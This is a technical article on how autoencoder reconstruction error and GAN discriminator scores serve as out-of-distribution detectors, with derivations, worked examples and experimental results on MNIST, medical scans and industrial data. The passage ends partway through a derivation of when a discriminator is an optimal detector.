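# Reconstruction error and discriminator scores as out-of-distribution detectors

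## How autoencoders and GANs are turned into detectors

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a single input comes from the same source as a model's training data. An input from a different source is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or an anomaly. The training data and anything else from their source are called normal data, which need not follow a Gaussian distribution. For example, a hospital may want to find retina scans that do not look like healthy ones, and a bank may want to find card payments that look unusual. Researchers split such problems into anomaly detection, novelty detection, one-class classification and a few more, but *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that they use the names interchangeably.

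Anomalies are hard to train on because they are rare and the next one may resemble none of the earlier ones. A classifier trained on recorded faults can perform badly, as a group at Siemens found in the 1990s. In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues built classifiers that used an electric motor's current to tell its healthy states from its faulty ones. They were 92 to 100% accurate on that motor, but on a second motor their accuracy was only 25 to 55%. A monitor has to work on a motor that has not failed yet, so the group abandoned classifiers and trained a network only on data from that motor's healthy operation.

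These detectors need a score they can compute without training on anomalies. Two types of neural network, autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to generate data, provide such a score as a by-product of training for another task.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder copies its input to its output by way of a short code. The encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ of $n$ numbers into a code of $q$ numbers, and the decoder $f$ turns the code back into $n$ numbers. Training adjusts both to make the squared difference between input and copy,

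$$\|x - f(g(x))\|^2,$$

as small as possible on average over the training data. If $q$ were as large as $n$, the network could simply pass everything through, and it would then copy any input at all. So designers usually make $q$ much smaller than $n$. This narrow middle layer is the bottleneck, and it leaves room only for the regularities that most training examples share.

Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, shows how the size of the code affects copies of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A code of 64 numbers gives good copies, and a code of 16 gives mostly legible ones. With 8 numbers, some digits turn into others, such as a 4 that comes back as a 9. If the encoder and decoder are both linear and the inputs are suitably normalised, the autoencoder is equivalent to principal component analysis, which describes data by its directions of greatest variation.

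The anomaly score, called the reconstruction error, is the same squared difference computed for a new input with the trained weights. Michelucci trained an autoencoder with a 64-number code on 60,000 images of digits, then added a picture of a shoe to 10,000 digits the network had not seen. The shoe had the largest mean squared error, 0.062. The next largest, 0.022, came from a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. One shoe is not much of a test, but it shows the mechanism working as intended.

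Salehi and colleagues split the assumption behind the method in two: a trained autoencoder copies unseen normal inputs about as well as its training inputs, and it copies abnormal inputs worse. Training directly improves copies of normal data but does nothing to make copies of other data worse, because the loss includes no anomalies. The second part of the assumption is therefore a guess about how the network behaves away from its training data. In *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020) make the related criticism that the objective is designed for data compression rather than for detecting irregularities. Even a well-copied normal input can get a high score, since, as Salehi and colleagues point out, shifting an otherwise perfect copy by one pixel can produce a high error.

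Kingma and Welling introduced a probabilistic relative, the variational autoencoder (VAE), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). For each input its encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the decoder works from a code sampled at random from the corresponding Gaussian. The loss adds a penalty on the code to the reconstruction term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\|x - f(z)\|^2 + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

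Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's Gaussian, $p(z)$ is a fixed reference distribution such as the standard Gaussian, $\lambda$ is a weight, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) describes the penalty as a regulariser. It keeps the codes close enough to $p(z)$ that decoding a random draw from $p(z)$ gives a plausible new example. For detection, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl leave the penalty out of the score and use only the expected reconstruction error in *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (2018). They mention the log-likelihood of the code under $p(z)$ as an alternative score.

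### Discriminator score

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared them to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a synthetic example $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an example and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the example is real training data and not the generator's work. Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

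$$\min_G \max_D \; \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big] \Big\}.$$

The first term is large when $D$ gives real examples values near 1, and the second is large when $D$ gives generated examples values near 0. The generator affects only the second term, which it can lower by producing examples that $D$ rates as real. In practice, training alternates between one or a few updates of $D$ and one of $G$. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the generator's objective slightly, to maximising $\log D(G(z))$, because early generated examples are so poor that $D$ rejects them with confidence, and the original formula then gives $G$ almost no gradient.

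Most users discard a GAN's discriminator after training, but it can serve as a detector. Its score $D(x)$ is high for inputs that look like training data, so $1 - D(x)$ or $-\log D(x)$ can be used as an anomaly score, which takes a single pass through one network to compute. This method assumes that the discriminator will give a low score to an input from a different source, as it did to the generator's fakes. But the discriminator was trained only to separate real data from those fakes. For example, one that learned to detect flaws in generated digits has had no training on shoes. In theory, there is also a problem if GAN training reaches its ideal equilibrium, because the optimal discriminator then outputs ½ for every input and its score cannot distinguish between them.

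The generator can also be used to score an input $x$, by searching for the noise $z$ whose output $G(z)$ is closest to $x$ and taking the remaining difference as the anomaly score. This method assumes, as Salehi and colleagues state, that a close match exists for a normal input but not for an abnormal one. The score is a reconstruction error, with the generator as decoder and the search replacing the encoder. Škvára and colleagues describe a GAN score that is a weighted average of the discriminator term $-\log D(x)$ and the distance between $x$ and a generated sample.

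### Early detectors

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams introduced autoencoders in 1986, and within a few years people were using reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), Pomerleau used a small network that steered a self-driving vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. He added a second set of outputs trained to reproduce the image. Training took about three minutes of human driving. The hidden units had learned to encode the road edges and lane markings of familiar roads, so the network reconstructed unfamiliar roads poorly.

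Pomerleau measured reconstruction error as one minus the correlation between the input image and its reconstruction. He chose correlation over plain distance because the mean and variance of the pixel values could change even on a familiar road. Over a quarter-mile stretch that began as a one-lane path and turned into a two-lane street, this error had a correlation of 0.92 with the network's steering error. The vehicle slowed down when the reconstruction was poor. It could also run several networks at once, each trained for a different type of road, and steer using the one with the best reconstruction. A quarter of a mile is a small sample, and Pomerleau attributed the success partly to the network's small number of hidden units and the narrow range of roads in its training data.

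Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, turned the idea into a general method of classification: train on positive examples, then reject whatever the network reconstructs badly. Petsche and colleagues arrived at the same design for motors at about the same time. (Pang and colleagues credit a later system, the replicator neural network, as the first of the kind, but these papers came before it.)

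GAN detectors came much later. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017) introduced AnoGAN, which they believed was the first. They trained a GAN on a million small patches from 270 retina scans without fluid, then tested it on patches from 10 other healthy cases and 10 cases with fluid in the retina. For each test patch, AnoGAN runs 500 steps of gradient descent to find the latent vector $z$ whose generated image best matches the patch. Its score combines the remaining pixel difference between the two images with the difference between their features inside the discriminator. The discriminator therefore serves mostly as a feature extractor, and its real-or-fake output isn't used in the score.

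### Test data and test designs

Four public image collections recur in the experiments on these scores.

- MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- Fashion-MNIST keeps that format and replaces the digits with clothes, shoes and bags. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) presented it as a drop-in substitute, with 7,000 images in each of 10 categories.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in 10 classes, 32 by 32 pixels each.
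- SVHN, which Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), consists of house-number digits from Google Street View, also in colour at 32 by 32. MLDatasets' *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset* lists 73,257 training digits and 26,032 test digits.

The image datasets differ in how much detail a network has to reproduce. According to *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026), the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST typically have more complex shapes and textures than the digits in MNIST. These two datasets share one image format, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN share another, so a network trained on one dataset in a pair can process images from the other without resizing.

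A dataset-pair test is easy to run. The detector is trained on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and a different one, such as SVHN, supplies the anomalies. A one-class test uses a single dataset, training on one class, such as the cats of CIFAR-10, and treating the other nine as anomalies. SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10's photographs in nearly every respect, including colours, backgrounds and the amount of fine detail, and a detector can do well on the dataset-pair test by picking up on any of these. In the one-class test, cats and dogs come from the same dataset and often appear against similar backgrounds, so the detector has to respond to the subject of the picture.

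Autoencoder and GAN detectors are normally trained on clean data, but real data are often contaminated with anomalies that nobody has found and removed. Michelucci considers this harmless when the share of anomalies is tiny. Card fraud, for example, makes up about 0.1% of transactions, so one can train on all of them. Pang and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can memorise the anomalies in its training data and will then reconstruct them with a small error.

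### AUROC, thresholds and base rates

Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. The AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input.

Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies score 3 and 5. Pairing each anomaly with each normal input gives six pairs. The anomaly at 5 scores higher than all three normal inputs, and the anomaly at 3 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted, with anomalies tending to look more normal than the normal data. Only the order of the scores matters, so $1 - D(x)$ and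 $-\log D(x)$ have the same AUROC.

On the retina patches, AnoGAN reached 0.89, while the discriminator's output alone reached 0.72. When Schlegl and colleagues replaced the feature comparison with an older term based on the discriminator's real-or-fake output, the combined score still reached 0.88, which they attributed to the pixel difference. So most of this early GAN detector's performance already came from reconstruction.

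A working system also needs a threshold, a score above which it raises an alarm. In the toy example, a threshold of 2.5 catches both anomalies but raises one false alarm. Raising it to 4.5 removes the false alarm but misses one anomaly. Normal data alone are enough to set the false-alarm rate, for instance by choosing a threshold that 5% of held-out normal inputs exceed, but measuring the detection rate requires real anomalies.

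How useful the alarms are depends heavily on the base rate, the share of anomalies among all inputs. Take a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs, and let 1 input in 1,000 be an anomaly. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 anomalies | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 normal inputs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,085 alarms, 90 (under 2%) are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.09%.

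The AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, so it does not show that precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls as anomalies become rarer. At the threshold Schlegl and colleagues report, AnoGAN flagged 73% of the patches with fluid and 11% of those without, with a precision of 88%. These figures imply that roughly half the test patches contained fluid. If 1 patch in 1,000 contained fluid, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision below 1%.

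When inputs arrive in a stream, a system can wait for repeated alarms before reporting a problem. The motor monitor of Petsche and colleagues reported a fault only if more than five of the last ten readings had a reconstruction error more than five standard deviations above the training average. When they wrote, the group had installed it at three sites and seen one failure, a clogged filter on a water pump. The average daily error rose from less than one standard deviation above the training average to more than twenty.

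## What reconstruction error measures in theory

An autoencoder can output only what its decoder can produce, so its reconstruction error is at least the squared distance from the input to the nearest possible output. The two are equal only if the network maps each input to that nearest output, which trained networks need not do, as Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues note in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026). In either case, the score depends on what the network can reproduce, so an input it reproduces exactly has zero error even if the training data contained nothing like it.

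A probability density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so a model that assigns more of it to the training data has less left for everything else. Training an autoencoder involves no such trade-off, and Yoon, Noh and Park stress in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) that reconstruction error is not a likelihood. In the ideal case described by *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the error rises wherever the density of the training data falls, but training does not enforce this. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, therefore warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

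### The linear case

The linear autoencoder is the easiest case in which to see how far reconstruction error can depart from a probability. Bouman and Heskes (2025) work through the proof in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, building on results from Bourlard and Kamp (1988).

Shift the data so that their mean is zero, and let the columns of the matrix $V$ be the first $q$ principal components, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Principal component analysis encodes an input $x$ as the $q$ numbers $V^T x$ and decodes them as $VV^T x$, the projection of $x$ onto the subspace that the components span. Now take any point $a$ in that subspace. It can be written as $a = Vc$ for some list $c$ of $q$ numbers, and its copy is

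$$VV^T a = V(V^T V)c = Vc = a,$$

because $V^T V$ is the identity matrix. The error is zero. Nothing limits the size of $c$, so $a$ can be any distance from the data. If all the training points lie within a distance $R$ of the mean, a point in the subspace at distance $R + \delta$ from the mean is at least $\delta$ away from every one of them.

A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum has the same property. Its encoder may multiply the components by an invertible matrix, but its decoder then multiplies by the inverse, so together they still compute $VV^T x$. Bias terms only shift the subspace so that it passes through the mean of the data.

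Suppose all normal data lie on the diagonal between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the code is a single number. The autoencoder then replaces both coordinates of an input $(x_1, x_2)$ with their average, and the mean squared error is $(x_1 - x_2)^2/4$.

| Input | Copy | Mean squared error | Distance to nearest possible normal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.71 |
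| (100, 100) | (100, 100) | 0 | 140 |

A threshold of 0.1 would flag (1, 0) and accept (100, 100), because the error depends only on an input's distance from the diagonal. A Gaussian fitted to the same data would also account for the input's position along the diagonal. If the data are spread evenly along the diagonal, (100, 100) is more than 170 standard deviations from their mean.

One way to turn the error into a density is to compute $\exp(-\text{error})$ for every input and divide by the total. This fails in the example because the error is zero along an infinite line, which makes the total infinite. Yoon and colleagues show that for linear autoencoders in general, this method works only if there is no direction in which the network reconstructs inputs perfectly. Their remedy, the normalized autoencoder, is trained to reconstruct inputs poorly away from the data.

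### Extrapolation beyond the data

Most autoencoders in use are non-linear, and many are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Bouman and Heskes show that a ReLU network can fail on the diagonal data in the same way. Let one hidden unit compute $\max(0, (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1)$, and let the decoder subtract 1 and output the result as both coordinates. The unit never cuts off a value for the training data, so the network copies them perfectly, but it also copies (100, 100) perfectly. The non-linearity removes the fault only in the opposite direction, where the unit does cut off values and (−100, −100) comes back as (−1, −1), with an error of 9,801.

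Bouman and Heskes then trained small autoencoders, all with a one-number code, on three synthetic datasets in the plane: 100 points from a single Gaussian, 100 from each of two Gaussians, and 100 along a noisy parabola. They counted a copy as nearly perfect if its mean squared error was below 0.1. For the single Gaussian, a ReLU network copied nearly perfectly in a region well outside the data, where its error was lower than over much of the area the data occupied. For the parabola, such regions were even larger.

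Their explanation is that beyond the edge of the data no more ReLU units switch on or off, so the network computes a single linear map plus a constant, and the linear argument applies again. However, the encoder and decoder may not match perfectly in this region. In that case, the error grows with distance, so the anomaly cannot be moved out indefinitely.

Such directions are exceptions. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) also treats a fully connected autoencoder as piecewise linear and finds that error tends to grow without limit as inputs get larger. The inputs to Zhou's autoencoder are another network's internal features rather than raw images. The growth in error would help a detector if anomalies had large features, but unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller ones, which are easier to reconstruct.

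Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, are safer far from the data. A final layer that combines a fixed number of them can only produce outputs within a bounded region, so a sufficiently distant input must have a large error. When Bouman and Heskes trained a sigmoid network on the single Gaussian, its low-error region ended about where the data did. Deep sigmoid networks are harder to train, though, because gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers.

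### Interpolation between clusters

Sigmoid units do not solve the problem when the normal data form separate clusters. When the data came from two Gaussians, both the ReLU and the sigmoid network had low reconstruction errors in part of the gap between the clusters. The sigmoid network's errors there were lower than those of many, but not all, normal points.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the low reconstruction error of some outliers to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder. When the code is a single number, the decoder's outputs form an unbroken curve. If the training data form two clusters, a curve that passes through both must cross the gap between them, and nothing in the training data makes the network reconstruct points in the gap badly. In their two-cluster example, outliers between the clusters had smaller errors than some normal points.

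An anomaly of this sort lies among the normal data, so it can be harder to catch than one far outside. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) had already described anomalies that a network reconstructs well even though their codes lie far from those of the training data, and proposed adding that distance to the score. But the distance may not be unusually large for an anomaly between two clusters.

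Images can also combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. Yoon and colleagues joined the top of one MNIST digit to the bottom of a digit from another class, with a blank strip between them. An autoencoder trained on whole digits copied many of these images well, and its AUROC for distinguishing them from real digits was 0.761. For digits with one half blanked out, it was 0.523, close to chance, although a half-blank image also leaves less to copy. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the network learns to reconstruct strokes and curves separately and has no check on whether the parts belong together.

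### Two experiments on handwritten digits

Bouman and Heskes looked for the same failures in a convolutional autoencoder that was trained on MNIST and encodes each image as only two numbers. A code this small can be plotted, so they could search the whole region around the training codes. They decoded each point on a grid into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder, and recorded the reconstruction error.

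In a network trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7, extrapolation produced a low-error area outside the region of the training codes. The image decoded from the point (−4.2, −5.2) shared some features with the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any normal digit was 8.47. (These figures must be totals over the image, since each pixel lies between 0 and 1.) In a second network, trained on 0 and 1, the low-error area lay where the codes of the two digits met, and the decoded image was a mixture of a 0 and a 1. Its error was 0.022, while the minimum for normal digits was 1.61. No error threshold could flag either image without also flagging every normal digit.

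The comparison favours the artificial images, because a handwritten digit has small irregularities that two numbers cannot describe, and these add to its error, while an image straight from the decoder has none. The error map also does not give the error of a real input with the same code as an artificial image, because the encoder maps many different images to each code. Some extrapolation is also desirable. Another low-error area in the second network, at the edge of the 1s, produced an unusually slanted 1, which a detector should accept.

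### The capacity dilemma

A narrower bottleneck reduces what the network can reproduce, including normal data. Suppose the normal data lie on the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can reproduce only one line, so it reconstructs normal points on at least one axis poorly. A two-number code can reproduce both axes, but a linear map that reproduces (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reproduces every other point in the plane, so reconstruction error can't distinguish anomalies such as (1, 1) from normal data.

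Yamaç and colleagues prove more generally that a linear map that preserves several subspaces also preserves every sum of points from them. A non-linear network could in principle reproduce only the two axes, but minimizing the training loss does not favor this. A network that copies every input perfectly has zero reconstruction error on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5.

In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan with a lesion added. Their ideal code holds all the information needed to describe healthy scans and none about lesions, so the decoder returns a healthy version of the scan and the lesion remains as the error. Training enforces only the first requirement, so they recommend reducing the information in the code until it matches that of healthy scans. The simplest way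 is to use fewer numbers in the code.

Three groups varied the size of the code and measured the AUROC. Yoon and colleagues trained on the digits 0 to 8 and used 9 as the anomaly. Denouden and colleagues trained on one digit at a time and used the others as anomalies; the table gives their results for training on the digit 2. Cai and colleagues trained on healthy chest X-rays from the RSNA pneumonia dataset and, separately, on brain MRI slices without tumours.

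| Numbers in the code | Digits 0–8 normal | Digit 2 normal | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.665 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.626 | 0.872 | 0.675 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.841 |
| 16 | 0.614 | 0.827 | 0.675 | 0.859 |
| 32 | 0.525 | 0.738 | 0.628 | 0.871 |
| 64 | 0.506 | 0.696 | 0.607 | 0.868 |
| 128 | 0.546 | 0.715 | 0.605 | 0.865 |

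Each column peaks at a different code size. Cai and colleagues attribute the larger best code for brain MRI to greater variation among healthy scans. A one-number code inverted the ranking of the brain scans. A code that was too large did very little harm on the MRI data, but it reduced the detector almost to guessing on the held-out 9.

The dilemma disappeared for Denouden and colleagues' networks trained only on the digit 1, which had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every code size from 2 to 798. This is probably because almost any other digit is harder to copy than a single stroke. Even the widest networks could not copy every image, because the layer before the code held only 98 numbers.

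*Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) suggests that detection should be best when the code has as many numbers as the data have dimensions, though the shape of the data can complicate this rule. A circle is one-dimensional, but a smooth encoder and decoder cannot reconstruct the whole circle from a one-number code without a break, so normal points near the break get large errors.

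In practice nobody knows the dimension of a set of X-rays, and it cannot be inferred from the training error. On the chest X-rays, the error on normal data kept falling until the code had about 512 numbers, but detection was best with 4. Cai and colleagues found their best code sizes by testing on labelled anomalies, which they acknowledge is undesirable. A user with only normal data could not do this.

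### Do autoencoders learn to copy everything?

Researchers disagree about whether real autoencoders turn into near-perfect copiers. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) argues that they can, and calls this the "identical shortcut". Its experiments used MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial inspection photographs in 15 categories such as bottles, screws and leather. Each network trained on normal examples from all 15 categories at once and reconstructed features that a pre-trained image classifier had extracted from the photographs.

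As training continued, the error on normal data kept shrinking, but the AUROC peaked and then dropped sharply. When the researchers converted the copied features back into images, the defects were visible. The drop in AUROC was smaller for a transformer than for the fully connected and convolutional networks. When they trained a separate fully connected network for each category, the AUROC kept rising as the error fell.

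Their explanation starts with a single layer that computes $y = xW + b$. If $W$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero, the layer copies every input perfectly, including any defects. As the normal data become more varied, their common features become harder to learn, so copying becomes easier by comparison.

Cai and colleagues reply that this argument leaves out the bottleneck. They prove that two linear layers that reduce $D$ numbers to $d$ and expand them back to $D$ cannot form the identity if $d < D/2$. Their proof is that the identity imposes $D^2$ conditions, and the two weight matrices have only $2Dd$ entries to satisfy them. By a standard fact about matrices, the product of the two has rank at most $d$, so it cannot be the identity for any $d < D$, which is a stronger result.

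This does not refute the experiment, because You and colleagues used networks with hardly any bottleneck. The networks reduced 272 features at each position in the image to 256, far above the limit of 136 that the proof of Cai and colleagues would set. They still could not compute an exact identity, but a network that loses 16 of 272 directions can copy its input very well. Cai and colleagues also concede that autoencoders below their limit reconstruct some lesions.

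Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code partly to prevent their network from learning to copy every input, but it still copied some images unlike any training digit almost perfectly. Yoon and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on MNIST also reproduced characters from other alphabets, though it failed on a picture of a shirt. A small bottleneck does prevent a network from copying everything, as Cai and colleagues argue, but an anomaly can still escape detection if the network copies that particular anomaly well.

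### How often anomalies escape

The proofs show that undetected anomalies exist, but not how often a detector will encounter them. In the linear case, the subspace with zero error has no volume, so a random input will almost never fall on it. Projecting noise that is equally strong in every direction onto this subspace preserves, on average, only $q/n$ of its squared length. With a 64-number code and 784 pixels, that is about 8%, and the other 92% counts as error. Noise images are also easy to detect in practice, and the MNIST autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues had an AUROC of 1.00 on them.

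Real anomalies usually have more in common with normal data than noise does. Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with the two-number code, but used the other seven digits as anomalies instead of decoded images. The AUROC was 0.866 with this code and 0.893 with a nine-number code. Errors were large for 8s but small for 1s, which Yamaç and colleagues attribute to the 1s lying close to the span of the three training digits.

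Bouman and Heskes report that the failures they found occur in some networks but not others, depending on which digits are treated as normal and on the random initial weights. A low-error area can vanish after one pass through the training data and return after the next. They recommend searching a trained network for such areas before relying on it, using gradient descent if the code is too large to plot. Finding one shows that the network has a fault, but not what share of real anomalies the fault affects.

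A high AUROC does not rule out obvious mistakes either. With a 16-number code, Denouden and colleagues' network for the digit 0 had an AUROC of 0.979, but it reconstructed some other digits that no person would mistake for a 0 better than at least 48% of the zeros in the test set. A threshold low enough to catch those digits would have wrongly flagged about half of all zeros.

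## What a discriminator score measures in theory

Unlike reconstruction error, which depends on what one network can copy, a discriminator score depends on two sources of data, the training set and the generator. An input's score can therefore change when the generator changes, even if the training set stays the same.

### The optimal discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the best possible discriminator for a fixed generator. Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the density of the real data and $p_g$ the density of the generated data. The quantity that the discriminator maximises is then

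$$\int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,\big]\,dx.$$

If $D$ can be any function, its value at one input does not restrict its value at another, so the expression in brackets can be maximised separately at each $x$. For positive numbers $a$ and $b$, the derivative of $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. The function is concave, so this is its maximum, and

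$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

The optimal score is 0.75 where real inputs are three times as common as generated ones. Rearranging the formula gives $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_{\text{data}}/p_g$, so ranking inputs by the optimal score is the same as ranking them by this density ratio. An input can have a high ratio because real data are common there, or because real data are very rare there but generated data are rarer still.

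### An example with Gaussians

Let the real data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and let the generator's outputs be one unit too large on average, so that they follow $N(1,1)$. Dividing one density by the other gives

$$\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{x^2 - (x-1)^2}{2}\right) = \exp(x - 0.5), \qquad D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(x - 0.5)}.$$

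A single sigmoid unit can compute this function exactly. At $x = 10$, ten standard deviations from the mean of the real data, the score is below 0.0001, which correctly marks the input as anomalous. At $x = -10$, which is equally far from the mean, the score is 0.99997. Real data would practically never include such an input, since their density there is only about $8 \times 10^{-23}$, but the score is high because the density of the generated data is 36,000 times smaller still. If half the anomalies lay near $-10$ and half near $10$, the discriminator's AUROC would be about 0.5, while distance from 0 would separate the anomalies from real data almost perfectly.

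Other generators give the same inputs very different scores. In the table, the real data always follow $N(0,1)$.

| Generated data | $D^*(-10)$ | $D^*(-3)$ | $D^*(0)$ | $D^*(3)$ | $D^*(10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, $N(1,1)$ | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Too narrow, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Too wide, standard deviation 2 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
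| Uniform from −20 to 20 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Identical to the real data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The narrow generator inverts the ranking because it produces typical inputs too often and unusual ones hardly ever. This lack of variety is a common fault in GANs called mode collapse. Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, trained a standard GAN on points from seven clusters arranged in a circle, and its generator ended up producing points from only one cluster. The wide and uniform generators both lead to working detectors because their outputs surround the real data.

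### A perfect generator

GAN training aims for the last row of the table. When Goodfellow and colleagues put $D^*$ back into the training objective, they found that the generator minimises

$$-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence JSD measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The minimum is therefore at $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, where $D^*$ is ½ for all real data. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) describes the same result in terms of the ratio $p_g/p_{\text{data}}$, which is constant over the real data at this equilibrium.

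A discriminator might still be a useful detector before training gets that far. In *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2018) expect the discriminator to draw a loose boundary far from the normal data at first, when the generator's outputs are almost random. They expect the boundary to tighten as the outputs improve, but once the outputs match the normal data, they expect the discriminator to drift towards ½ and detection to get worse. This suggests stopping training partway, but the training losses don't show when. Wang and colleagues chose when to stop by checking performance on a small held-out set, which presumably contained labelled anomalies.

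The derivation also does not determine the score at inputs that neither the real data nor the generator can produce. Both densities are zero there, so the formula gives 0/0. Changing $D$ at these inputs does not change the integral, and Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there. With the best generator, the optimal discriminator returns ½ for every input that the real data can contain. Haloui and colleagues argue that it returns ½ for every input, but this does not follow for inputs that the real data cannot contain.

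Many anomalies have zero probability under both the data distribution and the generator, and the theory doesn't define the discriminator's score for such inputs. For example, if a GAN trained on digits has a perfect generator, the training objective doesn't constrain the score of a shoe. The trained discriminator will still output a number, which depends on its architecture, initial weights and the course of training.

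The Gaussian example differs slightly because both densities are positive everywhere and the formula determines the score at the point −10. In practice, no training sample from either source would fall near −10, so a real network would have to extrapolate there too.

### Goodfellow's remark

In July 2017 Ian Goodfellow, the first author of the original GAN paper, answered an online question about whether GANs work for outlier detection. Haloui and colleagues quote his warning that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things." He explained that it separates real data from one specific alternative, the generator's output, so it would seem useful for anomaly detection only if one could make the generator produce data resembling the expected anomalies. He added that he did not work on anomaly detection and had not read the papers on it, but his point follows from the formula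 for $D^*$.

Haloui and colleagues write that a discriminator can detect only anomalies that resemble what the generator produced during training. This claim is too strong, even for the optimal discriminator. In the Gaussian example, the generator practically never produces a 10, yet 10 gets a very low score because it lies on the generator's side of the real data. A discriminator can catch an anomaly unlike any of its negatives (the examples it learns to reject), depending on where the anomaly lies relative to them.

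### When a discriminator is an optimal detector

Kliger and Fleishman (2018), in *Novelty Detection with GAN*, turned the condition in Goodfellow's remark into a proposition. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that if the density $p_{\text{novel}}$ of the anomalies were known, thresholding $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{novel}}$ would give the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate.

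Now suppose that a share $\pi$ of the generator's output consists of such anomalies and the rest of normal data:

$$p_g(x) = \pi\, p_{\text{novel}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{data}}(x).$$

Rearranging the formula for the optimal discriminator gives

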